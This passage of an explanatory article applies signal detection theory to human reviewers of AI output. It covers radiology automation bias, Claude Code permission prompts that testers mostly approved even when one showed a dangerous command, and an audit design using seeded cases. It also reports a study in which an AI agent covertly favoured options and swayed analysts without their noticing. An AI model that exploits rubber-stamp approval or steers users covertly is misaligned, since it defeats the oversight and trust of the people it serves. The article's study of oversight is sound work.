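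Agreement alone doesn't show whether the decisions improved. A later version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that reasons increased compliance without improving quality. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) says the newest version finds an improvement only for bare recommendations. With reasons, screeners made more false rejections, turning down proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The accounts differ on whether people who saw reasons still did better than those who had no help, but neither reports a gain from the reasons themselves. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it may undervalue unusual ideas too.

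Other kinds of explanation may work better. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced the AI cut junior readers' biased decisions on manipulated cases from 41.7% to 20.0%. A heatmap directs readers to a place in the image, where they can look for themselves.

### Radiologists who see the first reading

In double reading, two radiologists assess each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers saw the areas that a first reader had marked. The first reader was an AI system for about half the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. Sossavi and colleagues then weighted the results to match ordinary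 screening, where about 0.6% of cases are cancers.

Second readers recalled 20.8% of cases for further examination when the AI had read first and 16.8% when a radiologist had, but they caught fewer cancers after the AI (85.2% against 90.7%). A lower threshold for recall alone would have increased both recalls and cancers caught. Applying the formulas to these rates gives almost the same criterion after the AI as after a radiologist (−0.11 and −0.17), but lower sensitivity (d′ = 1.87 against 2.30). Working alone, the AI had wrongly marked 28% of the healthy breasts and the radiologists about 16%, and the second readers removed only some of the AI's extra false alarms.

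Splitting the readings by what the first reader had done reveals the second readers' threshold. Second readers kept the first reader's mark in 303 of 316 readings where it was correct and 201 of 394 where it was false. Where the first reader had marked nothing, second readers found 20 of the 52 missed cancers and added a false alarm in 55 of 998 readings of healthy breasts. Those counts imply a criterion of about −0.88 for marked breasts and 0.95 for unmarked ones.

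Seeing the marks probably caused part of this gap, but some of it would exist anyway, because different radiologists tend to be misled by the same shadows and to have trouble seeing the same faint tumours. The experiment had no condition in which the second readers worked without a first reading, so its results can't separate these two causes. The counts also combine human and AI first readers.

After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. This was mostly because second readers were readier to remove the AI's false alarms, so they were not simply deferring to it. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures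 beforehand, which would help anyone judge how much weight to give its marks.

Another experiment separates recognition from action more directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) had radiology residents classify breast images and then choose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents classified the image wrongly but chose the right management in 4.3%.

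When an AI marks nothing on a mammogram, that is also a recommendation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity was 32% higher without the AI than with it. The same influence can prevent false alarms. In one case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of ten readers marked a harmless area when reading without the AI, but only two did with its prompts on the screen.

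Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects clinicians from wrong machine suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks reduced the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, while the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The study had nine readers, so the results for each level of experience rest on very few people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, in which wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The first ten suggestions in that experiment were always right, which gave participants a reason to trust the system before it made errors.

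These experiments contain many more AI errors than routine screening does, and results from actual programmes are mixed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combines six studies and estimates the recall rate with AI at 0.95 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). Individual results ranged from 21% fewer recalls to 13% more. The review attributes the differences to where each programme sets the AI's threshold and how it resolves disagreements.

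### One dangerous command after dozens of safe ones

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each prompt carries an implicit recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action as the next step. A developer may answer dozens of these prompts a day, most of them about routine actions.

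Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

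Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the overall rate (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%), but the reason so few testers objected is less clear.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked safe commands. Without that false rejection rate, nobody can separate their threshold from their ability to recognise danger. Very different reviewers would produce the same catch rate:

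| Assumed false rejection rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |

Testers like those in the first row could tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but rarely objected. Those in the last row were blocking at random. Another possibility is that only 13.6% of testers read the dangerous command, and everyone who read it blocked it. That would be a failure of the stopping point, and it may be the most likely explanation because the command was clearly dangerous. Reading times for each prompt would help test it.

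The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people. Someone who approves everything quickly will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them, so the later group may have contained more testers who were careless from the start. The low-prevalence effect could also have contributed, even among testers who were not tired. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers would have to give every tester the same number of prompts and place the dangerous command at a random point among them.

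The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a destructive command and may have assumed that the environment was disposable, which would make them laxer than developers at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was justifying its decision to replace these prompts with an automated check by default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection against attacks.

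### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In Anthropic's usage figures, people doing their own work approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approvals at 93%.

An approval rate of 97% would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. A reviewer with d′ = 3 who applied the same criterion of 0.5 to both plans and commands would reject 39% of plans if 45% of them needed changes, and 3% of commands if just under 1% were dangerous. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a revision. The difference in rejection rates shows that these users do object when they see a reason to, but it does not establish that they apply a laxer standard to commands.

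The experiment includes a case where approval was clearly wrong, which the usage figures lack. Together they make it likely that many users approve commands with little or no reading. Users' settings also suggest this. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. People who use these settings have stopped reviewing the commands they cover.

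Such behaviour has an economic reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that the cost of keeping people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on output that is almost always correct. A developer notices every day how much time the checks take, but may never experience an accident that the checks would have prevented.

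### When agreement is justified

Going along with a machine is the right decision when the machine is more likely to be correct than the reviewer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability a and the reviewer, working alone, with probability h. If their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right when the two disagree are

[a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − h)/h]

These odds exceed 1 whenever a is greater than h. With a = 0.77 and h = 0.69, the AI is right in 60% of disagreements. If h is 0.85 instead, the AI is right in 37%, and reviewers should usually keep their own judgment. Both probabilities have to refer to the kind of item under review, because an AI that is excellent on average may do poorly on unusual cases. A reviewer may also have information about a case that the system lacked.

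People are bad at telling which AI advice to take. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten data sets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and online reviews. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Treating adoption as the positive response gives a d′ of only 0.43 for distinguishing good advice from bad. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, while people's final decisions were right in only about 52%, so on average they would have done better to adopt its advice every time.

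The residents and the startup screeners, by contrast, deferred to the machine. The order of events may explain part of the difference, because people who have already committed to an answer tend to defend it. Reviewers can therefore rely on a machine too little as well as too much, and teaching Berger and colleagues' participants to be generally more sceptical would have made them less accurate.

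Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person, who also does not see the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. By these averages they were right about 62% of the time, no more often than someone who always sided with the AI. They would help more on tasks people do well unaided. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people scored only 51%, the tiebreaker arrangement did worse in some comparisons than advice with explanations.

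When faults are rare, an AI that passes everything is highly accurate, but its approval carries no information. L is undefined for that system because it never flags anything. Whoever runs the review should therefore check passes and flags separately against outcomes that don't depend on the AI.

German breast screening provides such a check. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an alert appeared when a radiologist had read an examination as normal but the AI found it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these recalled women had the disease. Of the 1,905 women recalled even though the AI had tagged their examinations as normal, 20 had cancer, or about 1%. Accepting the alerts was clearly worthwhile. To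 judge whether radiologists should have accepted more, one would also need to know how many of the women whose 1,156 alerts were rejected were later found to have cancer.

A person's agreement with an AI is weaker evidence that the answer is right when the person has adopted the AI's answer than when they have reached it independently. If a person with accuracy h = 0.69 and an AI with accuracy a = 0.77 independently reach the same answer, it is right 88% of the time. If the person has merely adopted the AI's answer, it is right 77% of the time, however many people sign it. People may not know whether they have decided independently or adopted the AI's answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin gave 50 analysts an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options at each of four steps. The analysts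 chose the favoured option 86% of the time, and those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. Because both options were reasonable, following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. However, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, and the analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest.

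## How to measure a threshold nobody wrote down

Asking reviewers how strict they are does not work well. *On the same page?* found that examiners in clinical assessments could not estimate their own severity accurately, and that their estimates got worse after they received feedback on their marking. Some of the error may come from the question, because examiners placed themselves on a line from lenient to stringent and could have understood those words differently. Inferring the threshold from reviewers' decisions is safer, but the figures most organisations already collect about decisions are not enough to do this.

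### Approval rates, override rates and time per item

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty items and rejects 10% of sound ones. If 5% of 10,000 items are faulty, the reviewer approves 86.5% of the queue. A month later the approval rate is 88.6%. Any of the changes in this table could have caused the rise:

| What changed | Approval rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 100 |
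| The share of faulty items fell from 5% to 2% | 88.6% | 40 |
| The reviewer's criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.345 | 88.6% | 118 |
| The reviewer passed about 16% of items unread | 88.6% | 162 |

Escaped errors have more than halved in one case and risen by more than half in another.

An override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reverse, mixes decisions of opposite kinds. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 items and recommends passing the rest, and reviewers reverse 3% of its recommendations. They may have cleared 300 flagged items, which would make them laxer than the system, or rejected 300 items it had recommended passing, which would make them stricter. The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same defect. It also rises both when the system improves and when reviewers stop thinking for themselves.

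Time per item depends on the difficulty of the work, screen layout and interruptions, as well as on care. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that more skilled radiologists took longer over their reports but wrote shorter ones, so a manager who judged effort by report length would rank them in the wrong order. Time is most useful as a lower limit. A reviewer can't have read a ten-page document in two seconds, though they may also leave one open for ten minutes without reading it.

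A sudden jump in any of these figures is a good reason to investigate. Finding the cause requires items with known correct answers, or some substitute for them.

### Seeded cases

Exam boards routinely use seeding. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes how boards that mark on screen insert answers with a predetermined mark into each examiner's allocation. These seeds typically make up about 5% of the work. Examiners don't see the predetermined mark and generally don't know when a seed will appear. According to the official guide *Marking and moderation*, senior examiners select the seeds and agree on their marks after the exam but before marking starts.

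A review team can estimate its threshold by seeding the queue with faulty and sound items. It needs both because the catch rate alone cannot separate the threshold from sensitivity, which is how well reviewers can tell faulty items from sound ones. The right answers should come from evidence independent of the reviewers being measured, such as a later outcome, a laboratory test or a deliberately inserted fault. Previously approved items are a poor source of sound seeds because some contain errors that nobody noticed.

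Seeds should arrive in the same format as real items, including a machine recommendation and explanation. The system must withdraw each seed after the decision so that a faulty one never reaches a customer. For every decision, the team should store the item, the reviewer, the time, the guideline version and the machine's recommendation. In *Quality of marking*, Ofqual instructs exam boards to keep the same identifier for a response when more than one person marks it. Without a shared identifier, nobody can later match the decisions.

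### An audit over two quarters

Suppose a team seeds 300 faults and 600 sound items each quarter. The last column shows another possible outcome for the second quarter.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Alternative second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults rejected (of 300) | 240 | 210 | 210 |
| Sound items rejected (of 600) | 60 | 30 | 96 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% | 16% |
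| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.17 | 1.52 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The last two rows come from the usual signal detection formulas. In the second quarter, reviewers could tell faults from sound items about as well as before, but their threshold had become laxer: they required more evidence before rejecting an item. In the alternative quarter, they missed just as many faults and also rejected more sound items, so their sensitivity had fallen and their threshold had barely moved. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would see the same 10-point drop in both cases, although the two problems need different remedies.

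Accuracy on the seeds would not have revealed the change, because reviewers decided 780 of the 900 correctly in both the first and second quarters. But in a live queue of 10,000 items with 5% faults, the new threshold raises escaped errors from 100 to 150 and cuts false rejections from 950 to 475. The old threshold made sense if an escaped error was about 12 times as bad as a false rejection, and the new one if it was about 6 times as bad.

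Reviewers might instead have kept their threshold and stopped looking earlier. Passing an eighth of the items unread would also have reduced the faults caught from 240 to 210, but it would have reduced the sound items rejected only from 60 to about 53. The audit found 30 such rejections, so early stopping cannot explain the result by itself, though it may have contributed.

Chance could also produce such differences. The criterion rose by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.49) and sensitivity rose by 0.05 (−0.26 to 0.36). Both intervals assume that the decisions are independent. The audit provides strong evidence of a laxer threshold, but it does not rule out a moderate change in sensitivity.

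### How many seeds an audit needs

To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of seeded faults needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires 290 faults per period, a fall to 60% about 80, and a fall to 75% nearly 1,100. A team that seeds 50 faults per quarter has about a one-in-five chance of noticing the fall from 80% to 70%, so an audit of that size offers little reassurance if it finds no change.

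Also using the false rejections gives the comparison more statistical power. In the worked audit, the fall in the catch rate is 2.8 times its standard error, while the change in the criterion is 4.3 times its standard error.

Nine hundred seeds are 5% of a quarterly workload of 18,000 items. A team may handle that many items, but a single reviewer who decides 60 a day gets through only about 3,600 in a quarter. At the same seeding rate, that reviewer would see 180 seeds, 60 of them faulty, and would need about five quarters to reach 300 faults. Quarterly comparisons therefore work better for teams than for individuals. However, ten reviewers who each judge 30 faults provide less information than 300 independent decisions would. Comparing the same people in both quarters removes much of this problem.

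Ordinary medical studies give correspondingly rough estimates for individuals. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* calculated d′ and the criterion separately for six examiners who classified ultrasound findings in the parotid, a salivary gland, as malignant or not. The best examiner had a d′ of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 3.27), and the weakest had 0.83 (0.39 to 1.34). The data clearly separate these two examiners but could not reliably rank examiners with more similar results.

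### Showing old cases again

Seeds with known answers are expensive, and some organisations have none. Those organisations can still return old items to the queue without marking them as old. Because the items have not changed, any change in their rejection rate must come from the reviewers or their working conditions.

Suppose a reviewer judges 400 old items again, passing 40 that they once rejected and rejecting 16 that they once passed. If the reviewer were merely inconsistent, about as many decisions would change in one direction as in the other. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 500 tests, so the reviewer has probably become more lenient.

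The 400 items have to be a random sample of all earlier decisions. If the team returns only approved items, every change will be towards rejection, and even a reviewer with a steady threshold will seem to have become stricter. The interval must also be long enough for the reviewer to forget the item, and the screen should show the same machine recommendation as before.

Consistency does not prove that decisions are right, since a radiologist can miss the same faint tumour twice. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that readers agreed with themselves more than with one another.

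### Blind double review

Two people can judge the same random sample without seeing each other's decisions. If one rejects 12% of the items and the other 8%, the difference cannot come from the items they were given. It could come from skill, threshold or both, so a third person or a later check has to establish which rejections were correct.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 confirmed faults, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If that rate applies to all the faults, the second reviewer's 30 are half the total, so the sample contained 60. Together the reviewers found 50, so both missed about 10.

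This calculation again assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. In the earlier example of two reviewers who each catch half of 500 faults, 167 faults escaped both when their impressions correlated at 0.5. The overlap method would estimate only 41. Blind double review works well for finding differences between reviewers, but it tends to underestimate the number of errors they all miss.

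### Confidence ratings

If a reviewer rates how likely each item is to be faulty, instead of only passing or rejecting it, the team can plot several points on the reviewer's curve rather than one. The team does this by calculating what would have happened if the reviewer had rejected at each level. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) treats exam marks the same way. A marker who uses a four-point scale has three criteria, one between each pair of neighbouring scores.

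Suppose that in the first quarter of the audit, reviewers had rated each item as certainly faulty, probably faulty, possibly faulty or sound, and rejected those in the first two groups.

| Items rejected | Faults (of 300) | Sound items (of 600) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty | 150 | 12 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Certainly or probably faulty | 240 | 60 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Any suspicion at all | 276 | 156 | 2.05 | −0.38 |

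Sensitivity is nearly the same in each row, as expected if only the threshold differs. The table also shows what a stricter threshold would achieve without anyone trying it. In a live queue of 10,000 items with 5% faults, rejecting everything suspicious would catch 60 more faults but also wrongly reject 1,520 more good items, about 25 for each extra fault caught.

Ratings also test the assumption that the curves for faulty and sound items have the same width. If they do, a plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with a slope of 1, as it is here. If the faulty curve were 1.5 times as wide as the sound one, the slope would be 0.67, and d′ would change with the threshold.

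The meaning of "probably faulty" can drift just as the threshold for rejection can, so a team still needs seeded items to interpret the ratings. Reviewers must also rate every item in the queue, because a question that appears only on seeded items would reveal which ones they are.

### Radiologists and the patients who came back

When nobody knows the right answers in advance, random assignment can partly replace seeds. Chan and colleagues used it to study 3,199 radiologists and about 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. They recorded how often each radiologist's patients were diagnosed with pneumonia and how often undiagnosed patients came back with pneumonia within ten days.

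Radiologists at the same hospital usually read whichever X-ray comes next, so over thousands of cases they should receive equally sick patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. A difference in threshold alone can't produce that pattern, because if the radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases or the same number. Their skill must therefore have differed.

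Diagnosis rates ran from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and missed cases ran from 0.2% to 1.8% of patients. Chan and colleagues estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia, or 51 in every 1,000. At that rate, a hypothetical radiologist who sees 1,000 patients, diagnoses 89 and misses 2 has diagnosed 49 sick patients and 40 healthy ones. One who diagnoses 123 and misses 18 makes more of both kinds of mistake, having diagnosed only 33 of the sick patients and 90 healthy ones.

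To measure each radiologist's skill and threshold, Chan and colleagues added a model in which every image gives a noisy signal of the patient's condition, and the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a cut-off. In a simulation where every radiologist had average skill, diagnosis rates varied 39% less and miss rates 78% less. When the radiologists instead all weighed misses against false alarms in the same way, diagnosis rates varied 29% less, with no significant effect on misses. A high diagnosis rate was therefore an unreliable sign of caution among these radiologists.

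Less skilled radiologists tended to set a lower cut-off for diagnosing pneumonia. On average, the radiologists acted as if missing pneumonia was 6.7 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so a reader who often cannot see pneumonia clearly has good reason to diagnose it from less suspicious images. By the model's formula, a reader with average priorities should diagnose 11.8% of patients if they are at the 10th percentile of skill, and 9.5% if they are at the 90th.

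This cut-off differs from the criterion c, which is measured from the midpoint between the sound and faulty curves. Suppose two reviewers share the 6.7 ratio and 5.1% of the items each one sees are faulty. The best c is 0.34 for a reviewer with d′ = 3 and 0.51 for one with d′ = 2. The less able reviewer's higher c looks more lenient, but that reviewer should reject 9.7% of items, while the other should reject 7.6%. An audit should therefore report both error rates alongside c, especially when it compares people of different ability.

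The difference in skill also makes a uniform rule risky. In another simulation, Chan and colleagues imposed the best single cut-off on all radiologists. Unnecessary diagnoses fell, but missed cases rose, and the overall result was slightly worse than letting radiologists choose their own.

The most important assumption behind all this is that X-rays were assigned to radiologists close to randomly once the researchers accounted for hospital, hour, weekday and month. They tested this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, which strongly predicted who had a diagnosis of pneumonia but only weakly predicted which radiologist read the image. In 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the imbalance in the other characteristics was negligible, and the link between more diagnoses and more misses was even stronger.

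The method also requires that mistakes be discovered later. Untreated pneumonia usually gets worse, but a patient may go to a hospital outside the system, or may have caught the disease after the X-ray. Chan and colleagues allowed for later infections and got similar results when they restricted the data to patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals. They could not observe unnecessary diagnoses, because after antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia. They inferred them from an estimated pneumonia rate of 5.1%, which depends on the assumed bell-shaped curves. Without that assumption, the data only narrow the rate to between 1.5% and 7.4%.

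An organisation with a software queue can assign items to reviewers at random. The errors they miss will be harder to find, because a wrong sentence in a report does not send anyone back to hospital, as a missed diagnosis may. If complaints reveal the same share of every reviewer's missed errors, the basic comparison still works. A reviewer who rejects more items and also misses more errors than another cannot be equally skilled and only stricter. The comparison fails if important customers complain more and always get the same reviewer, because complaints then reveal a larger share of that reviewer's missed errors.

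### How exam researchers estimate severity

Exam markers seldom have a later outcome to compare with, so researchers often estimate their severity from the marks themselves. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the quality of the work from the difficulty of the task and the severity of the marker. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives a version in which severity can change over time. For neighbouring scores k − 1 and k, it amounts to

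ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (θ − β_i − β_rt − d_k)

P_k is the probability that the marker gives score k. θ is the candidate's ability, β_i is the difficulty of task i, β_rt is the severity of marker r in period t, and d_k is the extra difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k. The 1.7 only sets the scale. The same equation describes a reviewer if the only two scores are pass and reject.

Suppose an average marker is equally likely to give a certain essay a 2 or a 3. For a marker whose severity is 0.5 higher, the odds of a 3 against a 2 fall to 0.43, so when that marker gives one of these two scores, it will be a 3 only 30% of the time.

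The model can separate a harsh marker from a weak set of essays only if markers score some of the same essays. These shared essays must link all the markers, directly or through other markers, but not everyone has to mark everything. In Uto's simulations, severity varied between markers with a standard deviation of about 1. When two markers scored each essay and the model estimated each period separately, the typical error in a severity estimate was 0.40. It fell to 0.28 when the model assumed that a marker's severity would be close to its value in the previous period.

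Overlap shows only how severe markers are relative to one another. If all the markers become more lenient together, the marks look exactly as they would if the candidates had improved. Detecting a shared drift requires fixed points, such as seeds or old scripts that are marked again in every period.

The standard version also makes strong assumptions about markers. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it treats them all as equally consistent. They propose a model in which markers differ in consistency, become better or worse at telling candidates apart during a session, and react to the previous candidate. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* applied the older model to 142,030 marks by 1,259 examiners in a British medical exam, but could not include interactions, such as an examiner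 who is harsh only with certain candidates.

Park describes another method that estimates sensitivity and criteria separately without known answers. It infers each essay's true category from the pattern of scores that several markers give. In Park's simulations, changes in the markers' severity had little effect on how accurately the model classified essays, while changes in their ability to discriminate mattered more. This helps an exam board that corrects marks with such a model, but not a team that acts on each reviewer's raw decision.

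### How much severity drifts

A judge's severity can change within days. Park reports that Congdon and McQueen studied 16 judges who rated the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Severity differed significantly between judges and for the same judge on different days.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, measured how much examiners' strictness changed during a practical exam for medical students at Keele University. Between live students, some examiners scored videos of earlier performances. One group saw a given video early in the session and another saw it late. The videos averaged 19.9 points early and 18.6 late, on a scale from 6 to 27. Since the performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter.

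The researchers also looked for a trend across all the exam scores, most of which belonged to live students, and found none. Differences between the live students may have hidden the drift, or it may have affected only the videos, which examiners could tell apart from live candidates and may have judged less generously when they were tired. Earlier studies without fixed performances disagree on the direction of the drift. Scores rose by 0.88% per station in one and fell by 0.14% in another, but neither study could rule out a change in the students themselves.

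Estimates of severity also go out of date. Park cites a finding by Harik and colleagues that correcting scores for each examiner's severity helped for one or two months, but after five or six months the old corrections could make scores worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) likewise found that individual markers' characteristics were not stable between 2002 and 2014, which made predictions from one exam to the next difficult.

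Such drift need not have much effect in total. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that the cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on the reporting scale. The company sells test-scoring services and has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because some markers drift up while others drift down, and a total score averages over many answers. When one reviewer alone decides whether to release an item, there are no colleagues' errors to offset that reviewer's own.

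### What spoils an audit

Reviewers may recognise a seeded fault from an old date, a missing customer history or a familiar name. Suppose that in the second quarter of the worked audit, reviewers recognise a third of the seeded faults and reject all of those, but catch only 70% of the rest. The measured catch rate is still 80%, as in the first quarter, and the computed d′ rises to 2.49. The reviewers would seem more skilled when they had become laxer. An audit team can ask its reviewers afterwards whether they noticed any seeded cases. In the mammography study that hid cancers in a clinic's queue, no radiologist reported noticing an added case.

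The seeded faults may also be unrepresentative. Many teams build their seeds from faults reviewers have already caught, which leaves out the ones reviewers missed. Suppose half the real faults are obvious and reviewers catch 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 45%. The true catch rate is 70%. An archive of caught faults would contain about two obvious ones for every subtle one, and reviewers would catch 79% of seeds drawn from it. Faults found through complaints or independent checks are a useful addition. The team should also report the catch rate for each type of fault, since a change in the mix of seeds can look like drift.

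Sometimes reviewers fail a seed because the official answer is wrong. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* notes that exam monitoring implicitly assumes that the principal examiner's mark is correct. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) also compared the marks that examiners gave to seed scripts in June 2011 against official marks. If 30 of the 300 seeded faults were really sound, reviewers who caught 80% of true faults and rejected 10% of sound items would appear to catch only 73%. The computed criterion would rise from 0.22 to 0.33 and d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.89, even though their behaviour had not changed. Several experts should therefore judge each seed independently before it enters the queue. If they cannot agree, the item is better evidence of a gap in the guideline than of any reviewer's performance, and the team should analyse it separately.

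People may also behave differently because someone is watching. Under WJEC's *Marking quality assurance process*, the Welsh exam board can stop examiners during live marking if their work causes concern, and they must mark further items before continuing. This protects candidates but also gives examiners a reason to guess what the senior examiner would have written. Seeding all year helps because reviewers then have no audit week in which to be especially careful. Participation should also be compulsory. In the Keele exam, 76% of examiners agreed to take part, and those who declined may have marked differently.

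Seeds can move the threshold they are supposed to measure. Suppose 1% of ordinary items are faulty, and the team adds 300 faulty items and 600 sound ones to make a queue of 18,000. Faults now make up 2.6% of what reviewers see. Reviewers may become stricter because faults are more common, then go back to missing more of them when the audit ends. The team can reduce this effect by spreading the 300 faults over a longer period, but it will then take longer to detect drift in the threshold.

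## How to choose a threshold and write it down

The best threshold depends on how much worse an escaped error is than a false rejection, so an organisation has to decide this before it tells reviewers how strict to be. For example, an invented energy supplier uses an AI system to draft replies to customers about bills and tariffs. Staff review every draft before sending it. About 5% of the drafts are wrong, and the reviewers have a sensitivity (d′) of 2.

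### Who pays for each mistake

Suppose a wrong reply, which may lead a customer to pay too much or miss a deadline, costs the customer €30 on average and the company €12 in later calls and corrections. Rejecting a sound draft costs €5 in employee time to rewrite it and €1 for the customer's longer wait. An escaped error then costs €42, seven times the €6 cost of a false rejection.

If the company counted only its own costs, the ratio would be 12 to 5, or 2.4. The best catch rate under the cost formula from signal detection theory would then fall from 69% to 49%, and 257 of the 500 faults in 10,000 drafts would escape instead of 154. The company's accounts would show a saving because customers would bear most of the extra damage.

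Reviewers who have to guess how serious each kind of error is may well favour their employer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. The paper also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare claims with tax records between 2016 and 2019. Employees were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but managers set targets for volume. Many employees processed the notices without a proper review, and the errors harmed welfare recipients.

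The person who sets the ratio should therefore be accountable for both kinds of cost. At the energy supplier, that could be the head of customer service. The leader of the review team would be a worse choice, because the team's budget covers the rewriting but not the customers' losses.

### What the accountable person signs

Estimates in euros are rough, and some harms have no price. The head of customer service can instead compare what different ratios would mean for 10,000 drafts:

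| Cost ratio | Reject if the chance of a fault is at least | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Escaped errors | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
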